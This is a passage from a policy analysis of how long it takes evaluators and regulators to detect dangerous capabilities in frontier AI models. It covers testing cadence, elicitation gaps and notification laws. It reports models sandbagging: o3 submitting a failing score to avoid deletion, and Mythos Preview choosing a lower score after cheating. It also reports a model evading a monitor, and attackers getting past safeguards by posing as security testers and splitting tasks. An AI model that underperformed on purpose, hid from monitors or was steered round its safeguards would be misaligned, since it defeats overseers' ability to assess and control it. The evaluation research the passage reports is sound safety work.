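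A cap of this kind lowers *p* directly. In the earlier example of a 20-step intrusion, the weakest model had a 56% chance of failing all 50 attempts. If a cap allows ten attempts a day, those 50 take five days. Over 20 days, testers can make 200 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail falls to about 10%.

Outside evaluators have limited access as well as limited time. Most can only send a model prompts and read its output, which is called black-box access. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, which may bring out abilities that prompting alone does not. Charnock and colleagues suggest deeper access for models that make a large leap in capability. They point out that the EU code requires "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

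Even a generous assessment just before release comes too late for a rule that would halt training. If the only outside test comes at the end of a 90-day run, the average delay between a capability emerging and the test is 45 days, and training has finished by the time the result arrives. Some evaluators want to test during training instead. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that deployment is no longer the important barrier, because "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already". The week before Axios published his remarks, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

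Hobbhahn's argument concerns misaligned models. The case for testing early is weaker when the danger is misuse by the public, because the public has no access to an unreleased model. But a halt rule for either danger is meant to take effect before a model is finished, so it requires test results from the training period.

Outside testers have little power to insist on testing models during training. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to that dependence. OpenAI has since agreed to host embedded assessors from four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR.

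### Testing a moving target

Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training and keeps a "helpful only" version of the model, without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. A snapshot from pretraining has learned to continue text, so evaluators usually have to fine-tune it before it will attempt a task properly.

If a developer tests a model every *I* days and evaluators take *d* days to assess each snapshot while training continues, the developer recognises a new capability an average of *I*/2 + *d* days after it appears, even if the test is perfect. With quarterly tests and a four-week assessment, that is 73 days. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 129 days, and at that rate it would grow by about 16% during the assessment alone. A single model in training may improve faster.

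A model's success on a test for a dangerous capability stays informative longer than a failure does. Training seldom removes a skill altogether, so if a snapshot from day 10 can carry out an intrusion, the model on day 38 very probably can too, and a regulator can act on the old result. But if the day-10 snapshot failed, the model may have learned the skill in the four weeks since, so a regulator should not rely much on that result.

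Developers can test more often without shortening each assessment by running several at once. Starting a new four-week assessment every week cuts the average delay from 73 days to about 32, but it requires four teams working at any one time, each on a different snapshot. Charnock and colleagues stress that outsiders need continued access to the same version of a model, even after a newer one has replaced it, or nobody can repeat their results. To provide that access, the developer has to keep old snapshots running.

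Developers may be shorter of staff than of chips. They have to assign employees to oversee outside assessments, and Charnock and colleagues note that few companies may have people with both the experience and the time to set up secure access. More access also gives competitors and thieves more chances to steal a model's design or weights, and a long assessment can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and having one employee coordinate each assessment.

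Good tests are also getting more expensive to build. A customer asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder cybersecurity test in which models must find serious unpublished vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that building the test responsibly would mean buying information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

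Developers can also pause training to test a model while it isn't changing. If a developer pauses for three days after every 15 days of training, the run takes 20% longer. OpenAI has accepted overhead of a similar size for monitoring. According to Constantin, its new system adds roughly 20% to the compute used, and the company aims for an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The comparison is loose, because a developer can buy more chips to run the monitoring, while a pause delays the release, which could seem prohibitive in a race between companies a few months apart.

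A cheaper arrangement combines quick tests with thorough ones. Suppose an automated test runs every week and catches a capability 20% of the time, while a thorough test runs every quarter and catches it 80% of the time. Ignoring the time needed to analyse results, the weekly test alone would take an average of about 32 days to catch a capability after it emerges, and the quarterly test alone about 68. The weekly figure assumes that each run has an independent 20% chance of catching the capability. If the weekly test keeps missing the same capabilities, they will stay hidden until a quarterly test catches them.

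## How much do capability tests miss?

Frequent testing shortens the delay only if the tests can detect the capability. That depends largely on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. The gap between measured and best performance is close to zero on some tests, but on others it has made the most capable models look about a year less advanced than they were.

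*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for such gaps. It estimated how much extra training compute would have raised a model's score as much as improvements made after training, such as better prompts or tools.

This unit can be converted into days. Suppose a set of tools improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, and a 90-day training run uses compute at a constant rate. The day-18 snapshot then performs as well with the tools as the finished model does without them. If the model first has a dangerous capability with the tools on day 18, a developer that tests daily without them will not see it until day 90.

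### Prompts, tools and agent software

To carry out a long task, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps track of the work. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart report that the model then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first test had therefore missed nearly all of the model's ability to exploit these flaws.

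Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a more recent example, a test in which models try to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental one, far beyond the 40-hour mark. The second score also beat the 399-fold that the newer Mythos Preview reached with the standard scaffold. But these are best scores on a single task, and they are erratic. With the standard scaffold, the older Opus 4.5 had reached 252-fold, more than Opus 4.6 did.

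A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always improve a model's results. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) checked whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. METR retested Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI optimise for their own models. Both agents use much more elaborate prompts, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. METR found no significant difference with Claude Code, according to a forum post titled *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Claude Code may have made little difference because it is tuned to a family of models and not to METR's tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark do better than the general one they used for comparison.

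Evaluators can narrow this part of the gap by reading failed attempts, fixing whatever went wrong and trying again. Anthropic refines the prompts for its automated biology tests this way. The work is slow, and evaluators have to redo much of it for each new kind of task.

### Attempts and computing time

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. A model that reaches the limit fails, even if it would have succeeded with more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured the effect of raising the limit on five benchmarks, using six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right.

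| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
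| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is rough because it is based on 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks show little gain partly because their usual limits are already generous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on these benchmarks from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model's performance levelled off within the usual limit. AISI suggests that extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

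Hacking is that sort of work, and the effect there is large. AISI estimated time horizons on a suite of hacking tasks, using a stricter standard of 80% success. The most capable models had a horizon of roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. AISI had previously estimated, using the lower limit, that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. If a regulator set a threshold at 14 hours and every tester used the lower limit, the regulator would learn about 13 months late that models had reached it.

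A low token limit hides the most dangerous results first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI also ran seven models on this network and a simulated industrial control system, and found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This took no particular technical skill, so an attacker could get the same improvement by paying for more tokens.

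Evaluators can tell whether their limit is too low by plotting the success rate against the number of tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope at the limit as

*g* = [*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the success rate in percent. They treated a slope of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. The slope is then about ten points per tenfold increase, so the 43% is only a lower bound. On AISI's suite of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

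Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and whether it learns which ones failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, the higher limit added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they did not. The 8.3 is on the high side because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. On most benchmarks, scores without feedback fell when they counted only the first or last answer.

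Evaluators should match the test to the threat. An intruder usually finds out at once whether an exploit has worked, so a hacking test should allow many tries with feedback. Someone growing a virus from a model's instructions may not discover a mistake until much later, so a test without feedback is probably closer to that case.

For hacking tests, cost does little to justify a low token limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the maximum at less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. The time a test takes is harder to reduce. Epoch AI, a research institute, allows 10 billion tokens and seven days for each attempt at MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. If a capability shows up only in week-long attempts, at least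 a week will pass between D1, when the test starts, and D2, when staff recognise the capability.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

Snell and colleagues' forecasts depended on fine-tuning to bring out abilities that prompting did not. But evaluators rarely know beforehand what a model can do, so they can't tell whether fine-tuning has brought out everything.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password. A few good worked examples were often enough to recover it fully, and training on one hidden ability could bring back others. When the researchers had no examples but could score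 the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can recover an ability evaluators already know how to demonstrate, but weaker evidence that it can recover one nobody has seen before. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might discover a type of security flaw unknown to humans, and evaluators would have no examples of it to train on. The researchers in these experiments had also hidden the abilities by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may undo that more easily than it brings out abilities hidden for other reasons.

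Developers don't always try fine-tuning. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could, about 4–5% of the time, complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing. Anthropic believed this was close to the most prompting could achieve. It acknowledged that bringing out any substantially greater ability would take fine-tuning, which it had not attempted.

Refusals are a simpler problem, since the developer can test a helpful-only version. Anthropic found that refusals were lowering its ordinary models' scores on biological tests, so it runs those tests on both versions and reports the higher score. This is sensible because the helpful-only version isn't always stronger, and in the side-task test it did slightly worse than the ordinary model. Outside testers can do the same only if the developer gives them a version with fewer safeguards. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper,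 White-Box Access* (2026) argues that developers should provide at least that.

### Tests that every model passes

A test can also be too easy. Suppose the threshold is tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, but the hardest task in the test takes eight. A model that can manage ten-hour tasks and one that can manage hundred-hour tasks both get full marks, so the test can't show which of them has crossed the threshold. Evaluators call such a test saturated.

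In April 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most concrete and objectively scored tests. These included a set of automated research tasks that Anthropic had used to rule out danger, because a model that failed them presumably lacked skills it would need to speed up AI research dramatically. Mythos Preview outperformed top humans on all of these tasks, as had the models immediately before it. The tasks could therefore no longer show that a model was below Anthropic's threshold, which is roughly the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

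Passing the tests did not show that Mythos Preview had reached the threshold either, so Anthropic had to rely on weaker evidence. It looked at trends in performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and asked staff what the model could do. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level after three more months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic concluded, mainly from its daily use of the model, that it had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. A regulator can ask to see a test score and repeat the test, but it would have much more trouble checking a developer's impression of how well a model does research.

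Anthropic also disclosed oversights, found late in its evaluation, that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. The system card describes a bug that could have had this effect. In some tests, it limited models to 200,000 tokens at once, even when they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the affected tests for Opus 4.6, and its conclusions did not change. Still, an error like this could delay D2 without anyone noticing, because low scores caused by a bug look the same as low scores caused by a weak model.

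AISI has had a similar problem with its hacking tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI explains that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. It kept the limit so that it could compare models, accepting that this understates what they can do. This is reasonable for measuring a trend, but a regulator using the same scores to enforce a threshold would act too late.

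Evaluators can write harder tests. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* cites a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and an unreleased model 62.8%, so the test can still measure some further improvement. According to the forum post about METR, evaluators are also likely to find new kinds of measures, but these probably won't be in human hours. For example, METR might be able to tell whether a model makes researchers ten times as productive without knowing whether its time horizon exceeds 200 hours. A halt rule with a 200-hour threshold would then be unenforceable.

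### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently during the test. Deliberately underperforming on a test of ability is called sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score.

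Models recognise many tests without mentioning it. O'Brien cites AISI results in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested, using a method that translates the model's internal activity into words. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing, Anthropic found some form of this awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated conversations, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary work by its staff. Apollo Research notes that the model rarely put this awareness into words, with rates of 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for spoken. The method is rough, and a second technique agreed with it only weakly. The 7.6% counts single turns, so it can't be compared directly with the 80% for Opus 4.6.

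A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes the test result. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its reasoning about being tested. This is a change in what the model tends to do, and it gives little evidence about whether models hide what they can do.

Anthropic checked for hidden ability more directly by having another model read 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. Staff reviewed the 20 flagged transcripts and found one case of possible sandbagging, in which Mythos Preview had cheated and then chose a lower score, apparently to avoid suspicion. This low rate is somewhat reassuring, but the check relied on what Mythos Preview wrote, and most of its awareness of being tested did not appear in its writing.

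### Can evaluators put a bound on the gap?

Defenders of testing can reply that evaluators only need to draw out at least as much capability as an attacker could, not find the model's absolute limit. Evaluators would do this by fine-tuning the model and giving it good tools, then add a safety margin for what they may have missed. In one safety framework quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the developer promises to match the effort spent on elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. Stelling and colleagues scored this commitment at 75%, far above the usual marks, but noted that the framework doesn't specify those resources or how much compute goes into fine-tuning. The EU's code of practice requires both good elicitation and a safety margin, according to Apollo Research.

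Evaluators have the clearest advantage over attackers when the public can reach a model only through the developer's own service. They can fine-tune the model and remove its refusals, while attackers have to get past its safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept in *Declare and Justify* that developers may be able to justify assuming adequate elicitation in this case. The advantage is lost if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Even if neither happens, a government might put more skill and money into elicitation than the evaluators did.

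Comparing evaluators with human attackers works much less well for a misaligned model acting by itself. Evaluators then have to get close to the model's true limit, because the model may use abilities they never found. Barnett and Thiergart consider it unclear how anyone could currently justify assuming that evaluators have come that close. They propose that developers publish and defend such assumptions, and that development stop if outside experts find the defence inadequate. The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on developers. Taken literally, though, it might halt most frontier training immediately, since they believe that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified.

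Past gaps between test results and what models can do are a poor guide to how large an allowance should be. Using Claude Code made no significant difference to METR's results, but raising the token limit multiplied the time horizon in AISI's hacking tests by seven. The gap may also be growing, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. An allowance based on last year's models could therefore be too small for this year's.

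Evaluators can measure how a model's score changes with computing time and see whether it has levelled off, but they can't do the same for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Before Project Naptime, nothing about GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% suggested that the model could score 71% or more. Evaluators learn the size of such a gap only when somebody finds a technique that closes it, and sometimes a user does so after the model's release.

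## Which capabilities were found only after release?

When users get more out of a released model than its evaluators did, the evaluators may have missed a dangerous capability. A better prompt may draw out something the model could do all along, which is pure detection lag. But users may also have given the model new tools, trained it further, or got round safeguards that were blocking an ability its developer already knew about. In those cases, D0, the day the capability was present, has to be determined more carefully.

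| What made the difference | When to date D0 | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|
| A better prompt | When the weights could first do it | Detection lag |
| Tools or agent software | When a competent evaluator could have combined the model with such software | Detection lag, from that day |
| Further training | When the retrained model gained the ability, unless the training was trivial | Detection lag for a new model |
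| A way round safeguards | Unchanged, because the developer already knew of the ability | How long the safeguards held |

The rule for agent software is a compromise. If D0 were the day somebody built the software, developers would benefit from not trying, since a company that never built good agents would appear to have a short lag. Dating D0 from the weights alone would count against evaluators for not using tools that nobody had invented.

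### Step-by-step prompting

The best-known example of a better prompt comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Researchers usually put a few solved examples before a question, showing only the answers. The paper's prompts also included the reasoning for each example. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%, and that of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%.

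A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got a model to write out its reasoning without giving it examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then used a second prompt to extract the answer. This raised the score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

How long the ability had gone unnoticed depends on the version. Both of those GPT-3 results come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI released in March 2022. Wei and colleagues first posted their paper in January, and the result for this model comes from a later revision. Their technique was therefore public before the model was, and Kojima and colleagues' sentence followed about two months after release. The original GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to users in June 2020, is a better test of the lag. Kojima and colleagues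 ran it on MultiArith too:

| Version | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples, answers only | Eight examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 3.3% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 33.7% | 93.0% |

The first paper on prompting with examples that include reasoning appeared about 19 months after the original GPT-3's release, and the paper on prompting with a single sentence appeared about 23 months after it. These delays are minimums, because the weights existed before the release. If a regulator had set a threshold of 40% on MultiArith, GPT-3 would already have exceeded it in June 2020, but evaluators using the standard eight examples would have recorded 8.1%.

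This took a long time to find, even though it required no special equipment. One reason is that the technique makes small models worse. When the examples in the prompt included reasoning, the score of a GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion parameters on GSM8K fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, so anyone who tried the idea on a small model first would probably have dropped it. Results also depend on who writes the prompt. Two researchers on Wei's team could not write one that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

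In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published a prompt that asked a model to split a problem into steps, but they did not test it systematically. Kojima and colleagues later did, and text-davinci-002 scored 72.2% on MultiArith with that prompt.

The case shows that a simple method can go unused for well over a year on one of the most closely studied models in the world. But arithmetic isn't dangerous, and no regulator was waiting for the result. A single sentence is also less likely to make such a large difference today, since developers now train models to reason before answering.

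### What further training adds

The same table helps to separate an ability that training adds from one that it only makes easier to reach. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions, and this seems mostly to have made an existing ability easier to bring out. With the prompt "Let's think step by step", text-davinci-001 scored 47.8% and GPT-3 scored 19.0%. But GPT-3 had reached 44.3% with worked examples, so fine-tuning raised the best score by only 3.5 points.

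No prompt in these experiments brought the original model anywhere near the 93.0% that text-davinci-002 reached, so it is fairer to treat the ability as new and to date D0 from the later training. Kojima and colleagues note that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the versions' training differed, so outsiders cannot tell how much effort the improvement took.

The effort needed to bring out a capability affects how the lag should be counted. In experiments with password-locked models, fine-tuning on a few worked examples was often enough to recover a hidden ability. A regulator should treat anything that takes so little effort as elicitation and count the lag from the original model. But months of reinforcement learning effectively produce a new model, with its own D0. There is no natural line between the two, but a sensible one would be how much training a likely attacker could afford,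 which changes as training gets cheaper.

### Better software for a released model

A more recent example comes from mathematics. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) took an already released Google model and had it write a solution, then repeatedly check and revise it. They tested it on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, within days of the problems becoming public.

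With this loop, the model solved five of the six problems. Huang and Yang report a baseline accuracy of only 31.6%, even with the best of 32 candidate solutions selected. Evaluators who gave the model many attempts would therefore still have underestimated it. xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 also solved five problems each with the loop; their baselines were 21.4% and 38.1%. The test had only six problems, but the improvement was large for all three models.

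Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and a stable version in June. The paper appeared on 21 July, about four months after the preview and five weeks after the stable version. The loop consisted of prompts and repeated calls to the model, which Google's evaluators could have assembled before release, so the whole gap should count as detection lag. GPT-5 had no such gap because anyone could already copy the method when it came out in August.

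Part of the delay for Gemini came from the test. Nobody could have tested the model on the 2025 Olympiad problems in March, and a high score on older problems would have been hard to interpret because they may have been in its training data.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Attackers also build software around models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and later attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

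To get Claude to cooperate, the attackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms carrying out defensive tests and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Their software then passed these tasks to several copies of Claude, which scanned networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

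Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic did not publish a start date. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues cyberattacks, places the campaign in September 2025, though that date may reflect Anthropic's account. If it is right, the campaign ran for about two weeks at most before Anthropic noticed. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts, warned affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after noticing the activity and about seven weeks after those ten days ended.

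This was partly a newly discovered capability and partly a way round safeguards. Anthropic already knew that its models could hack. Its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and it had reported an earlier case in which people directed the attacks much more closely. The company was surprised by how quickly the abilities had developed at scale. The attackers relied mostly on open-source security tools and wrote their own code to connect them. An evaluator could have built something similar, so that part of the surprise should count as detection lag. The lag can't be measured from a release date because Anthropic did not identify the model versions involved.

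It is also unclear which capability threshold the campaign crossed. The threshold in the hypothetical 46-day case was a complete network intrusion carried out unaided. In an example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude was therefore not strictly unaided, but a regulator who cleared the model for that reason would have missed most of the danger.

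### The June 2026 directive

The best example of bypassing safeguards to reach a known ability came nine months later. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, so officials knew the model could hack before it came out.

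The US government learned after release that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with the White House on Thursday 11 June, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which cites Politico. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

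On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials later described the export controls that followed as a last resort.

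The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both versions down for everyone. By about 10 p.m., Fable 5 was offline, three days after its release and a day after Jassy's warning.

Anthropic complied but disputed that the finding justified a recall. It argued that the bypass was narrow because it unlocked one kind of behaviour, whereas a universal bypass would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It added that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Since no developer can make a model fully resistant to such tricks, the company warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments"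 across the industry. It also objected to the procedure. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). We Got This Covered, an entertainment news site, relayed a senior White House official's claim that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Even if the agency did confirm that the bypass worked, that would not address Anthropic's point that other models could do the same things.

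To support that point, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could weigh against it.

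If the result is right, it is a problem for the government's case. Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Either writing that exploit was a dangerous capability, and regulators had missed it in a cheap public model for about eight months, or it was routine, and Fable 5 had revealed nothing new. A better argument for the government would have been that a technique effective on a small flaw might also work on a serious one. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

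The dispute ended within three weeks. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this set comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in ordinary programming work. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

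This outcome doesn't show who was right. The government may have lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw, or because officials came to accept that the flaw was minor. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticises the government for improvising without a binding framework. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common severity scale for bypasses. The first criterion in Anthropic's proposal is how far a bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

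The detection lag in this episode should count as close to zero, because the government already knew about the hacking ability. The two days between release and Jassy's warning measure how long it took someone to report a gap in the safeguards to officials. The directive also stopped people from using a model but did not stop training. A bypass would matter more under Amodei's proposed rule, where weak safeguards could be grounds for a halt even when the capability is already known.

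### Why published weights are different

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within five hours of the letter because users reached it only through services that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can't make other people delete their copies, and adding a classifier to its own servers doesn't affect copies running elsewhere.

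People can keep searching a model for new abilities for as long as they have copies of its weights. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues tried the prompt "Let's think step by step" on GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published in 2019. The prompt usually doesn't help small models, and GPT-2's score fell from 3.2% to 2.2%. If the prompt had revealed a dangerous ability, nobody could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

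Once a model's weights are published, any competent user can fine-tune it at low cost. Users can remove its refusals this way and leave out any separate filters, so a regulator should assume from the first day that the model's known abilities are available without safeguards. Before publication, testers therefore have to estimate what people will get the model to do over the following years with prompts, tools and further training, including methods that don't yet exist.

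Incidents involving downloaded models would also be harder to notice. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its systems, where it eventually noticed their sustained activity. If a group ran a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer would have no record of the requests. The first evidence might come from a victim, who might not know that an AI model was involved.

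Published weights cannot be recalled, but detection lag could be shorter for models released this way. Many more people can study them, with deeper access than most outside evaluators get, so they may find the models' abilities sooner. The best published models also trail the best private ones by some months, so once a private model has shown a dangerous ability, regulators have reason to expect it in published models before long.

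Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, points out that government efforts to restrict software have generally failed, including the American attempt to limit exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. If Washington had decided in June that finding the Amazon vulnerabilities was too dangerous to allow, it would also have had to deal with Kimi K2.7. That model belongs to a series for which its Chinese developer, Moonshot, has published weights.

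A halt rule has the same problem. It can require a developer to stop its own training run, but anyone with a published snapshot can continue training from it, so those copies may never reach D4, the day training stops.

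## When must developers notify a regulator?

In the hypothetical 46-day case, staff recognised the dangerous capability on day 27 and the regulator heard about it on day 41. A legal deadline could shorten those two weeks, but only if it ran from the day staff recognised the capability. In the EU and the three American states that regulate frontier models, the notification clock usually starts with a large training run or an incident.

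| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | The model has "high-impact capabilities", or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | No fixed limit ("without undue delay") | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The company learns that its model played a part in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
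| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines, or has reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The developer has reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
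| All three states | The developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| All three states | A regular date for summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state office that receives incident reports |

### Large training runs in the EU

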